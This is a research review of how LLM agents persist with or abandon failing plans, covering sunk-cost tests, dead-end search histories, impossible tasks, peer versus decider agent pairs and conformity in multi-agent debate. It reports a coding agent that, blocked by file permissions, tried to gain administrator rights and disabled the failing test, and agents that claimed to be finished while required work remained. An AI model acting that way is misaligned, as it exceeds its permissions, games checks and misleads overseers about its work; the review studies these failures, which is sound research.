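Some explanations of human escalation depend on what other people will think of the decision-maker. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested whether persisting earns trust. In their first experiment, 429 people read a story much like the radar-plane question. Those who read that the chief executive had finished the inferior product rated the executive's integrity at 4.10 on average, compared with 3.77 among those who read that the executive had cut the losses. Ratings of benevolence showed a similar gap, but the difference in perceived ability was smaller and not statistically significant.

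The second experiment tested these opinions by letting each of 602 participants send part of a cash bonus to a supposed partner who had answered the same business question. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the partner could return some of it. Participants sent 60 per cent of their money to partners who had chosen to persist and 47 per cent to those who had chosen to stop. A third experiment, with 1,589 participants, found that the greater trust in people who persisted was partly deserved, because they returned about 15 per cent more than people who stopped.

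Dropping a failing project may therefore harm a manager's reputation, which could make persistence reasonable for the manager even when it is bad for the organisation. Yet people in the third experiment were no more likely to persist when they knew that their partner would see their choice. Dorison and colleagues suggest that participants had already internalised how others would judge them. Alternatively, reputation may have had little effect on their choice.

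An LLM agent working on one coding job normally has no career or lasting reputation to protect. Face-saving and the usual form of self-justification also depend on feeling embarrassed by a bad decision, and there is no good reason to assume that an LLM does. It could still act as if it did, because its training text includes many examples of people defending their choices and admiring those who persist, and its context may contain its own arguments for the plan. A test that varies only who made the first decision could therefore find an effect of responsibility in an LLM without showing that the model has anything like pride.

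The group mechanisms depend on fewer assumptions about motives. A majority can outvote a correct minority whether its members are people or LLM agents, and a discussion can produce a one-sided record that every agent rereads at the next step. Prospect theory falls in between. People may gamble because a sure loss feels painful, but a model could learn the same pattern of choices from text without feeling that pain.

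## Whether a single LLM agent clings to a failing plan

An LLM may lack some of the motives behind human escalation, so only experiments can show whether an agent working alone stays too long with a failing plan. Its persistence when alone is the baseline that a team's structure strengthens or weakens. An agent might persist because its prompt mentions money already spent, because it keeps following an approach that has led nowhere, or because it doesn't recognise that the task is impossible. Researchers have mostly tested these causes separately, and a model that ignores money already spent may still keep working on an impossible task.

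### Money already spent

The simplest test gives a model a short story about a project and asks whether to continue. But LLMs are trained on text about such experiments, so a model may recognise the test and reproduce the famous human result or the textbook's advice. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) describes a study designed to separate such recognition from a genuine effect. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, business stories with and without a sentence about earlier investment. The prompts either named the psychological effect under study or presented the story as a routine task, and the stories either followed the textbook scenario or described invented projects that the model was unlikely to have seen in training. Bose also varied whether the model was given an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none.

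These variations make twelve combinations, with about 160 answers in each. In nine of them, the model chose to continue exactly as often with the sentence about earlier investment as without it. In the other three, the difference was at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in Bose's baseline for people.

Naming the experiment can greatly change this model's behaviour. In another part of the study, gpt-oss-120B never went along with a unanimous wrong majority when the prompt described a routine group task, but did so in 83 per cent of trials when the prompt mentioned the classic conformity experiment. With sunk costs, neither naming the experiment nor using the textbook story produced an effect. The model might still have learned a general rule to ignore sunk costs and applied it to every story, and testing it on invented projects cannot rule that out.

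The stories' wording is a more serious limitation, because they describe continuing as unpromising and stopping as more cost-effective. Past spending inflated Arkes and Blumer's students' estimates of the chances of success, but it has little room to do so when a story already gives those chances. Bose tested sunk costs on only one model, but cites a set of tests in which eight models showed weak or negligible effects. The investment task that Barkett and colleagues gave to an LLM is also a short story.

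### Dead ends in the record

After a long run, an agent's context contains a record of failed attempts, which is much more than one sentence about money. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether such a record keeps an agent pursuing a wrong approach. They generated small collections of fictional documents and asked questions that could be answered only by following four documents in sequence. One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The chain of documents that leads to the answer starts with the delegation that supplied the curator. Another chain starts with the organising committee and never reaches the answer.

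Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu put ten searches along the dead end, with their results, into its context as if the agent had run them. The agent could then make 12 calls of its own to search or open documents. They counted the agent as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned a page where most documents belonged to the productive route.

A long context might distract a model whatever it contains. To control for this, other runs began with ten searches about unrelated people and organisations from the same collection, in the same layout and at nearly the same length. The difference between the two histories shows what the dead end adds. Xiao and Yu's results imply these percentages of runs with a switch:

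| Model | After a neutral history | After a dead-end history |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 85 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 83 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87 | 24 |

With no history, every model switched every time. A neutral history lowered the switch rate of Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, by 13 points, and the dead end lowered it by another 63.5. Much of the drop appeared within two dead-end steps. The other affected models' rates fell by between 3.6 and 17.4 points. Claude Opus 5's rate fell more than that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models do not always seem to change course sooner.

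Some of this persistence may be rational. The dead-end record contains names that look relevant to the question, while the neutral record contains no leads. An agent might reasonably follow a promising name for a few more searches, although 12 calls should be enough to try something else.

Another comparison presented the earlier steps as written notes, attributed either to the agent itself or to a previous assistant. The attribution made no reliable difference for any model. Staw's explanation of escalation depends on personal responsibility, but these agents responded to the contents of the record, apparently regardless of who was said to have written it.

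Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version in which the agents did all the work themselves, while the search tool steered their first five searches towards the dead end. Claude Opus 5 reached a sixth search in 199 of 200 runs and switched in 85 per cent of those. Qwen3-Next, which had appeared the most persistent when given a prepared history, usually finished before it had a fair chance to change course. It reached a sixth search in only 25 runs, but switched in 24 of them.

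Coding agents sometimes repeat themselves much more literally. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes Gemma, an open model from Google, trying to write a program in the language OCaml. It got stuck 14 times on the same kind of error, and for the last seven turns it alternated between two earlier attempts, resubmitting identical code. Then it identified the error, and the program passed every test with its original algorithm. Resubmitting the same code was pointless, but dropping the algorithm would have been a mistake. The shop team's forty failed patches might likewise reflect a bad design, or a good design that the team was repairing in the wrong way.

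### A game with a known best choice

A search agent that fails to switch shows persistence, but not necessarily escalation. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) includes a fishing game in which researchers can calculate when a player should switch. The player fills nets with crab, octopus or fish, and each full net earns a point. Each round offers a different quantity of each animal. A net can hold only one kind, so switching to another means losing whatever is already in it.

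Suppose a net holds 33 units and already contains 10 of crab. If crab comes in at 3 units a round and fish at 8, finishing with crab takes eight more rounds, while starting again with fish takes five, so the player should switch. With 24 units of crab in the net, finishing takes only three rounds, so the player should stay. Past catches matter because they reduce the time still needed to finish, c. In the actual game, offers drift and sometimes jump, so the researchers estimated the value of abandoning the net with a tree search, which works through possible future rounds.

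Each player's indifference point, calculated from the choices, is the value of abandonment at which the player is equally likely to stay or switch. An ideal player's is zero, while a positive number means staying too long and a negative number means switching too soon. People averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49, Qwen3 32B 2.67 and GPT-5 4.55. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each, so its indifference point was effectively infinite. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, averaged −1.68 and filled about 20 nets, compared with about 39 for people.

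Playing well depends on more than the tendency to persist. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse alternatives after switching. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on both measures, though its training data may have included the published human data.

These models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest systems. The game still shows that an LLM can persist well beyond the best stopping point without any story about a failing investment. Sonnet 4.5 almost never switched in the game, whereas the later Sonnet 4.6 switched in 93 per cent of runs in the search study after ten dead-end steps. The tasks differ as well as the model versions, since switching took the search agent only one call but emptied the net in the game.

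### Tasks that cannot succeed

An agent must recognise that a task is impossible before it can stop for that reason. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave LLMs 50 planning problems, ten of which had no solution. In one of these ten, a parcel had to reach a city whose only truck was missing. The instructions explained how to declare a problem unsolvable, and a formal verifier checked every plan and action.

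Across several prompting methods and agent designs, the models recognised impossibility in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 per cent. They called a solvable problem impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so their claims of impossibility were almost always right. In the earlier voting model, q is therefore about 0.09 and the false-alarm rate is close to zero, which favours letting any one agent stop the plan. Three agents with independent errors would then recognise about 24 per cent of impossible problems. Copies of one model would probably recognise fewer, because the successes were concentrated on a few problems.

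The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, all of which lack the long reasoning that newer models use. Most agents that failed to recognise an impossible problem didn't persist for long, because about nine in ten of them attempted a forbidden action, which immediately ended the run. The study therefore provides good evidence about whether agents recognise impossibility, but little about how much effort they waste.

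Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested newer models. They took tasks that several models had solved, removed the tools that all the successful attempts had used, and asked each model to judge, before starting, whether the task was still feasible. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead in 23.5 per cent of cases on average, and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9 per cent. Models were better at detecting infeasible tasks with their reasoning mode turned on. Using a planner and an executor instead of one agent cut the rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6 to 17.5 per cent. This drop might reflect better judgement or a greater readiness to stop, since a system that rejected every task would have a rate of zero.

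In long coding runs, the evidence that a plan is failing is often already in the agent's context. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed obstacles in otherwise solvable repair tasks. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in files it had no permission to change. By the fifth step, its context contained the refused edit, the files' ownership and a refused attempt to change their permissions. The agent still kept retrying until its 80 steps ran out, and along the way it tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test.

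Across eight models, 98.6 per cent of runs that needed outside help collected enough evidence to show that they needed it, yet 33.5 per cent used up the whole budget. Fixed rules determined when the evidence was sufficient, so the first figure shows only that the facts were in the context; the model may not have drawn the conclusion. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports a similar gap between receiving a warning and using it. Failed and successful coding runs received visible error signals about equally often, but 92 per cent of successful runs responded to at least one before recovery became impossible, compared with 37 per cent of failed runs.

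### Giving up too early

Agents also abandon tasks they could finish. *PlanBench-XL*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), contains 327 retail tasks in which an agent must find suitable tools among 1,665 and use them in the right order. The prompt tells the agent that every task is solvable and allows up to 100 turns. GPT-5.4 solved about half of the tasks. In 77 per cent of the failures Liu and colleagues analysed, it ended by stating that it could not determine or provide the answer. Gemini-3.5-Flash ended 91 per cent of its failures by searching repeatedly without finding a useful next step. Two other models more often submitted a wrong value.

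Despite these different endings, the GPT and Gemini runs usually went wrong in the same way. In over 70 per cent of each model's failures, the agent made some progress, took an unhelpful step and never made progress again. Across the models, before 78 per cent of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent had already retrieved into its context at least one tool that could have moved the task forward.

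In a harder version with some tools blocked, the software told agents to keep exploring whenever they tried to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points from this. An agent that can't choose a better next step gains little from more steps, so rarely giving up is not in itself a sign of good judgement.

Early stopping is common in other long tasks too. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents acting as advocates for patients, 71 per cent of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent said it was finished while required work remained. Only 219 reached the 150-action limit. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs stopped before the limit, whereas Inkling reached it in 54 per cent of its runs.

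*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two unnamed models. One produced nearly the same reasoning at consecutive steps in 55.3 per cent of samples, often reusing a plan that had failed. The other did so in only 3.6 per cent but tended to give up.

### Why short stories predict long runs poorly

The most direct comparison involves gpt-oss-120B, which showed practically no sunk-cost effect in Bose's stories but wrongly went ahead with 24.3 per cent of the impossible tasks that Cheng and colleagues built. These results are compatible because a model can correctly ignore past spending and still overestimate p, the chance of success.

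A single model's persistence also varies with the setting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly continued with 29.4 per cent of impossible tasks in a set of function-calling problems, but 99.1 per cent in a set of longer customer-service conversations. No single persistence score would describe that model well, and a ranking of models on one kind of task may not hold for another.

A short story also presents stopping as an explicit choice, whereas in an ordinary coding loop the agent has to raise the question itself. Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a tool for handing a blocked job to a person reduced the share of runs that used up the budget from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. The tool's instructions made clear that leaving the job unfinished could be acceptable. The tool barely helped Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it, and it led to a few handoffs on tasks that would have recovered. Chen and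 colleagues attribute the agents' persistence to training that rewards finished tasks. This is plausible, but they did not compare models trained with and without such rewards.

The shop team's choice of model could therefore determine whether a stopping rule helps or hurts. If each agent tends to give up on solvable tasks, as GPT-5.4 did in the retail tests, the team would abandon more good plans by letting any one agent cancel the design. If the agents tend to keep searching until the budget runs out, the same rule would help only when at least one of them votes to stop.

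## Two equal agents compared with a decider and an adviser

In their August 2025 paper, Barkett and colleagues gave the same failing plan to pairs of equal agents and to pairs with one decider and one adviser. The equal pairs escalated in 99 per cent of runs, compared with 46 per cent for the pairs with a single decider. No other published experiment seems to make this comparison for a failing plan. However, the paper omits details needed to interpret the gap, and some of its figures contradict one another.

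The comparison was the third of four studies, all using o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In the other three, the model played a lone investor, an adviser, and an executive with a personal stake in the failing division.

### The same model on its own

Study 1 repeated Staw's task 2,000 times. In half the runs, the model made the first investment itself, and in the other half it played a newly hired executive who inherited a predecessor's choice. The table shows how many million dollars of the second budget of 20 million went to the division that had received the first investment. It also gives the human averages from Dhanda and colleagues' replication.

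| | o4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Division declined, decider had chosen it | 4.65 | 8.41 |
| Division declined, someone else had chosen it | 5.18 | 6.99 |
| Division recovered, decider had chosen it | 14.41 | 11.49 |
| Division recovered, someone else had chosen it | 14.19 | 9.02 |

After bad results, o4-mini gave a division it had chosen itself only about half a million dollars less than one it had not chosen, whereas Staw's students gave more to a division they had chosen. The model's allocation differed far more between good and bad results, by 9 to 10 million dollars, compared with 2 to 3 million for people. The model never gave more than 8 of the 20 million to a division that had declined after the model chose it.

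The human pattern that o4-mini reversed is uncertain. Białek and colleagues failed to replicate it, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another replication with mixed results. The half-million difference is also hard to attribute to responsibility alone. When the model had made the first choice, the prompt included a warning that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. That warning, which was absent for the newly hired executive, might be enough to make a model slightly more careful.

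*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) included a test for escalation before Barkett and colleagues' paper, which they present as the first investigation of escalation in LLMs. In that test, a model sees a past decision, attributed either to the model or to someone else, along with evidence against it, and is asked how willing it is to change the decision. Still, Study 1 is consistent with Bose's later finding of no sunk-cost effect in another model.

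### Advising someone else, and having a personal stake

In Study 2 the model was a consultant. A vice-president had made the first investment and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to switch to the other one. These are the percentages of runs in which the model endorsed the proposal, with 500 runs in each cell:

| Vice-president's proposal | After good results | After bad results |
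|---|---|---|
| Reinvest in the same division | 5.6 | 0 |
| Switch to the other division | 85.8 | 12.6 |

After bad results, the consultant never endorsed reinvesting in the declining division, but it also rejected most proposals to leave it. After good results, it usually endorsed leaving the recovering division, to which the same model had given more than 14 of 20 million in Study 1. Perhaps someone swapped the labels for good and bad results. That would explain the 85.8 per cent, but it would also mean that the consultant never supported reinvesting in a recovering division. Barkett and colleagues also report an overall escalation rate of 26 per cent, which they reach by counting every endorsement in the table as support for escalation, including endorsements of a switch. Because these problems are unexplained, Study 2 is weak evidence that the model gives good advice about failing plans.

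In Study 4, the model played a vice-president under heavy pressure. The character had championed one division for over two decades, while that division declined and a rival division gained ground. The character held stock options that depended on the failing division, feared for its job and reputation, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. When asked to divide 50 million dollars, the model gave the failing division an average of 69 per cent over 2,000 runs.

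This shows that a prompt can get o4-mini to favour a declining division, but the study had no comparison group without the personal story. Barkett and colleagues tested the average against an even split, but the model might not have chosen an even split without the story either. The stock options also gave the character a financial reason to support the division, so the model may have chosen what benefited the character even though it harmed the company, without being influenced by past investment.

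The answers were also strangely uniform. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61 per cent, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60 per cent. The reported average and spread are roughly what you would expect if almost every run had produced one of those two numbers. The two percentages correspond to about 32.3 and 41.8 million dollars, which are odd amounts to choose when dividing 50 million. They could have come from a calculation built into the task or an error in extracting the answers. Either way, 2,000 runs that mostly repeat two answers contain much less information than a sample of that size normally would.

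### Peers or a single decider

Study 3 used the investment task again, with 251 pairs of peers and 249 pairs of a vice-president and an assistant. Both kinds of pair exchanged three rounds of messages before the final allocation. In every run, the pair was responsible for the first investment, which had turned out badly.

The pairs of peers escalated in 249 of 251 runs, and the pairs with a vice-president escalated in 115 of 249. The difference is 53 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance can't explain it.

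The rule for combining two opinions can't explain it either. The vice-presidents avoided escalation in 54 per cent of runs. Suppose each peer was also willing to withdraw 54 per cent of the time, and the pair went on investing unless both were willing. If the two agents judged independently, the pair would escalate with probability

1 − 0.54² ≈ 0.71.

If the two agents always reached the same verdict, the pair would escalate 46 per cent of the time, the same rate as a single decider. Two copies of one model should fall between these figures, probably near the lower one. The peers escalated 99 per cent of the time, so either the peer arrangement changed the agents' inclinations or the scoring treated the two kinds of pair differently.

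### Checking the figures

The headline counts, 249 of 251 and 115 of 249, are consistent with the main statistical test. Barkett and colleagues report a chi-square of 174.77, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the arrangement made no difference. Recalculating it from the counts gives 177.4, or 174.77 with the usual correction for small tables. The reported effect size, 0.591, also follows from the counts.

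In describing the test, the accompanying text wrongly gives about 68 as the number of escalations expected in each arrangement if authority made no difference. With 364 escalations in 500 runs, the expected number is about 182, and 68 is the expected number of runs *without* escalation. This looks like a writing slip, and it doesn't affect the result.

A more serious problem is that the paper's figures for the average share of the budget given to the consumer division are inconsistent. The paper gives 0.992 for peers and 0.462 for pairs with a vice-president, but 0.487 overall. The two groups are almost equal in size, so the overall average should be 0.728. The group averages are identical to the escalation rates, 99.2 and 46.2 per cent, so the table seems to contain the wrong variable.

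The overall average consumer share of 0.487 is probably correct, because it is consistent with the other reported figures. Barkett and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.369 for the consumer share, and an average gap between the two divisions of 12.70 million dollars, with a standard deviation of 7.54 million. The gap figures give a mean squared distance from an even split of 0.136. The share's standard deviation gives the same result if the average share is 0.487, but 0.188 if the average is 0.728. The underlying allocations therefore seem sound, but the paper never shows how much money each kind of pair put into the failing division.

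It also gives no cut-off for calling an allocation an escalation. A natural cut-off would be more than half of the 20 million going to the failing division. But if the consumer division was the failing one in every run, that cut-off doesn't fit the reported averages, because the 136 runs without escalation would have had to give that division a negative amount on average. So either the failing division varied from run to run, which seems likely because the agents were supposed to have chosen it, or the cut-off was lower than half.

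The cut-off for escalation matters most when comparing pairs with a single agent. Barkett and colleagues conclude that peer discussion reversed the rational behaviour the model showed alone, but they report average amounts for the lone agent (Study 1) and the share of runs that escalated for pairs (Study 3). If escalation means giving the failing division more than half, none of the 500 comparable solo runs escalated, since the highest amount was 8 million, and even the vice-presidents did far worse than a lone agent. If it means giving the division anything at all, at least 96 per cent of the solo runs escalated, given their average of 4.65 million and standard deviation of 0.88 million. The peers would then have behaved much like a lone agent, and the vice-presidents would have been unusually willing to withdraw completely.

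On the first reading, developers should avoid pairing agents for such decisions, especially as equals, whereas on the second they should add an adviser to a lone decider. The paper's discussion is also confusing because it lists Study 3 among the studies in which the model behaved rationally, then soon calls that study's peer result perhaps the most concerning of all.

### Why the peers might have escalated more

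Deciding jointly may have made the agents more likely to persist. If two agents chose the division together, each might treat the plan as a shared commitment, or count only part of the failure as its own. If so, pairs that inherit a predecessor's investment should escalate much less than pairs that made the investment themselves. Study 3 has no pairs that inherit an investment, and the paper doesn't explain how the peers made the first one.

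Study 1 makes diluted responsibility an unlikely explanation for the escalation in Study 3. When the lone model had no responsibility for the first choice, it gave the declining division only half a million dollars more. Removing part of an agent's responsibility should therefore have had even less effect, unless the presence of a partner changes how the model reacts. Researchers could check by asking each agent to divide the credit or blame between itself and its partner after each outcome, as *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) did with pairs of agents that looked for food where a predator might catch them. If shared blame is the cause, escalation should be most frequent among peers who assign much of the blame to each other.

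Another possible explanation is early agreement, in which one peer proposes a split, the other accepts it, and the remaining messages elaborate on it. In that case the final allocation should usually match the first proposal, and the gap should shrink if both agents commit to an allocation before they read any messages. But o4-mini alone gives less than a quarter of the money to the failing division, and if the first proposal resembles that, quick agreement would produce pairs that withdraw. Early agreement can explain the result only if the first proposals already favoured the failing division, which would itself need explaining.

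Discussion could also have pushed the agents away from their starting point. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested whether LLM groups move further in the direction they initially favour, as human groups often do. Across 24 versions of the simulation, the average shift was close to zero (−0.09 scale points), though individual versions shifted noticeably in both directions. None of the other discussion rules tested clearly increased the shift. So discussion among LLM agents doesn't reliably make a group's view more extreme or reverse it.

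A later experiment by the paper's first author measured who yields to whom. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rated the same film review, saw each other's ratings and then revised their own, with about 500 pairs in each condition. When the copies were equals, one moved towards its partner in 42.5 per cent of trials and the other in 44.1 per cent. When the prompts made one a senior expert and the other a junior trainee, the senior moved in 24.1 per cent and the junior in 59.2 per cent. The total amount of yielding hardly changed, but the junior accounted for much more of it.

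Rating films is very different from making investment decisions, and the agents that rated films never exchanged arguments. Still, if a vice-president also yields less than a peer does, its final decision should stay closer to the one it would have made alone. That would help explain why the pairs with a vice-president escalated less than the pairs of peers. But if a lone agent never puts more than 8 million into the failing division, it would not explain why the pairs with a vice-president escalated in 46 per cent of runs.

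The wording of the prompts may matter more than the authority they describe. Study 3 used only one prompt for each arrangement, and 250 runs of one prompt can't show how the model responds to equality in general. The peer prompt, for example, might have made the agents more concerned with reaching a common position than with the figures. If wording is the cause, paraphrases that keep the same decision rule should change the escalation rates substantially. A cleaner test would call the agents A and B in both arrangements and change only the sentence about who decides.

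In Barkett's film experiment, the results depended heavily on how the prompts described status. In a pilot version, the prompts described the partners' credentials and expertise, and the gap in yielding between the high-status and low-status copies was 6 points, which could have been chance. In the main version, the prompts assigned the roles of team leader and trainee and stated whose judgement took precedence, and the gap rose to 35 points. Barkett interprets this as the models treating stated authority as an instruction about how to weigh the two opinions. An explicit rule that the vice-president decides might therefore have a real effect even if the title alone has little.

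Prompts can also change a model's choices without producing the human pattern the experimenter had in mind. People tend to take more risk while a loss is still open and less once they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested for this pattern using more than 50,000 responses from several models to gambling scenarios. The models' bets depended on how the prompt described the loss, but the models bet more after larger settled losses, the opposite of what people do. So a large difference between the peer and vice-president prompts doesn't show that the agents went through anything like human escalation.

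The last possible explanation is scoring error. A program or another model has to extract an allocation from the agents' final messages, and peers might end with two statements where a vice-president gives one. If the scorer sometimes read the wrong number, or mixed up which division the pair had originally chosen, the error could affect one arrangement more than the other. In that case, scoring the transcripts by hand or moving the cut-off should change the gap. Walsh and Barkett had a related problem when they altered a small model's internal activity. In one setting, 106 of 216 answers to one group of prompts broke the required format, and they warn that such answers can yield misleading numbers.

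The original transcripts would settle much of this. A footnote in the paper by Barkett and colleagues links to the experiments, analysis and results, but no public repository seems to be available. Both later studies link to their repositories. Without the transcripts, other researchers can't look up the first proposals, apply another cut-off or check which division was failing. A fixed feature of the prompt or the scoring also seems at least as likely as a social process to explain the count of 249 out of 251, because the results of a social process would normally vary more from run to run.

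### Larger groups and later models

Nobody appears to have repeated Study 3 with a newer model or a larger team. The closest later experiment covers other biases. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated foreign-policy experiments that had compared human groups of equals with groups under a leader. They gave each GPT-4o agent the profile of a survey respondent and formed 406 groups of peers and 365 groups in which advisers advised a leader. After the discussion, every agent privately recorded a decision. The group's decision was the median answer in peer groups and the leader's answer in groups with a leader.

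One of the three tasks is relevant to failing plans because it tests the prospect-theory idea that people gamble to avoid a sure loss. The agents chose between a safe and a risky response to an epidemic, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. Both kinds of group chose the risky response more often when the outcomes were described as lives lost, as people did. So neither arrangement removed a tendency that could keep a team investing in a failing plan.

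The other two tasks gave less consistent results. Deaths in a military incident made human groups of both kinds more likely to suspect hostile intent, but among LLM groups this effect was clear only under a leader. In the third task, human groups showed no clear tendency to mark down a proposal because an adversary had made it, and LLM groups under a leader showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether any effect differed between the two arrangements, and they note that a significant result in only one doesn't establish a difference. They found no gap like the one between 99 and 46 per cent, but their agents had no earlier investment to defend.

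Their peers also didn't have to agree, since the group's decision was the median of their private votes. After discussion, the LLM peers disagreed more than human peers on the epidemic task and less on the other two. If the peers in Study 3 escalated because they had to produce a joint answer, private votes might remove much of the effect.

Team size could also change the result. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can strengthen individual models' biases, create new ones or overturn the preferences models have when alone. Results from solo runs could therefore, in principle, reverse in pairs. They also found that these effects do not grow steadily with the number of agents, so a result for two agents is weak evidence about teams of three or ten. Two equals who disagree are deadlocked until one gives way,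 but the three agents in the shop team can settle a disagreement by a two-to-one vote.

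## How equal agents come to share an error and keep it

In Barkett and colleagues' study, peer agents almost always escalated, but the paper doesn't show how the two agents reached agreement. Other researchers have studied in detail how equal agents discuss a problem, and measured whether the agents gave a wrong answer, not whether they kept investing in a failing plan. Their quiz questions have answer keys, and an agent that changes its answer loses no earlier work. These experiments can show how equals come to share a mistake and stop questioning it, but applying the findings to the shop team's fortieth patch is an inference.

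### From separate answers to a single one

The standard procedure is multi-agent debate, which Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in 2023. Each agent first answers the question independently, rather than arguing for an assigned side. The software then shows each agent the others' answers and reasoning alongside its own previous answer, and asks for a revised one. This repeats until all the agents agree or a fixed number of rounds has passed, and the most common answer becomes the team's. The team is flat because no agent can overrule another.

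Suppose two of the three shop agents independently conclude that the failing test has a small, fixable cause, while the third concludes that the design can't work. The first-round majority, which is based on the answers agents give before they interact, favours another patch. In the second round, the third agent reads two arguments for patching. If it gives way, anyone who reads the latest round of messages will find unanimous support for patching the design, even though the agents have run no new test.

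An agent may change its answer before it has reasoned about the other agents' arguments. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, running debates between three copies of the same model. In the control, the same agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. Where an agent had changed its answer, the researchers went back and forced it to answer right after reading the round's messages, before it could write any reasoning. In debates, this forced answer matched the new answer the agent later gave in 49 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 13 to 35 per cent in the control.

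So when an agent in the shop team writes that it has reconsidered and now supports the patch, its explanation may only elaborate on a choice it had already made. The other agents' reasoning still matters. For one of the three models, reasoning shown without answers had about twice the influence of answers shown without reasoning.

### How easily an agent gives way

An agent conforms when it changes its answer towards that of others because they hold it. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, an early test of conformity with 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone and, in a separate run, after six other agents have given scripted answers. The conformity rate is the share of its originally correct answers that become wrong. When all six agents gave a wrong answer, large models from five families lost between 10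 and 40 per cent of their correct answers, and 23.5 per cent on average. Smaller models could lose far more, with Qwen2-7B losing 95 per cent compared with 29 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter version.

In another version, the six agents answered earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer to the last one, and the average loss rose to 31.3 per cent. For Llama 3 70B, increasing the number of correct rounds from one to five raised the loss from 34 to 44 per cent. A coding team's early successes might similarly make its members slower to question one another when the plan starts to fail.

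Weng and colleagues also tested the reverse, with agents that had been wrong earlier but now gave the correct answer. The tested models then lost 47.2 per cent of their correct answers on average. BenchForm counts this as conformity too, although the models were moving away from the group's current answer. Disagreeing with the group is therefore not a reliable sign of good judgement.

How often a model adopts other agents' errors can also depend on how the prompt describes those agents. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models on nine tasks, each time showing the model seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer in 13.3 per cent of trials when the prompt did not identify the participants. The rate was 16.4 per cent when the prompt described them as members of the model's own family, but this increase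 could be due to chance. It was 6.9 per cent when the prompt described them as GPT models, a family that included none of the tested models.

Much of the uncertainty about the same-family effect came from Llama-3.2-3B, which followed unlabelled participants in 40.8 per cent of trials and conformed less under every label. Without this model, the increase in conformity was statistically clear. Arbitrary labels also affected conformity. Models assigned to a blue group in the prompt followed a wrong blue majority in 16.4 per cent of trials, but a wrong green majority in only 4.2 per cent.

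The wrong answers were the same in each case, so this resistance came from the label alone. A team that mixes models from different companies might therefore show it only if its agents know, or can guess, which model wrote each message. They would also risk dismissing an outsider's correct warning. Asking models to reason step by step before answering was a safer remedy. It halved conformity to unlabelled participants, to 6.7 per cent, and removed most of the differences between labels.

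### The same pull without a speaker

A conformity prompt reports that other agents chose an answer, but it also puts that answer into the model's context, usually several times. Either could change the model's mind. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two using six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and seven sets of questions. After the model's first answer, they inserted a block of text and asked again. These are the percentages of initially correct answers that became wrong:

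| Text before the second answer | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| A wrong answer stated six times, with no speaker | 66.5 |
| The same wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4 |
| The same wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4 |

Attributing the answer to people did not increase the effect beyond that of the bare statements, but attributing it to experts added 13 percentage points. A wrong answer that was not among the options had little effect (15.2 per cent), so the models weren't simply copying any letter they saw. The effect also didn't depend on exact repetition, since it was almost as large when each line used different words. Even a wrong answer inside what looked like a corrupted log overturned 67.7 per cent of correct answers.

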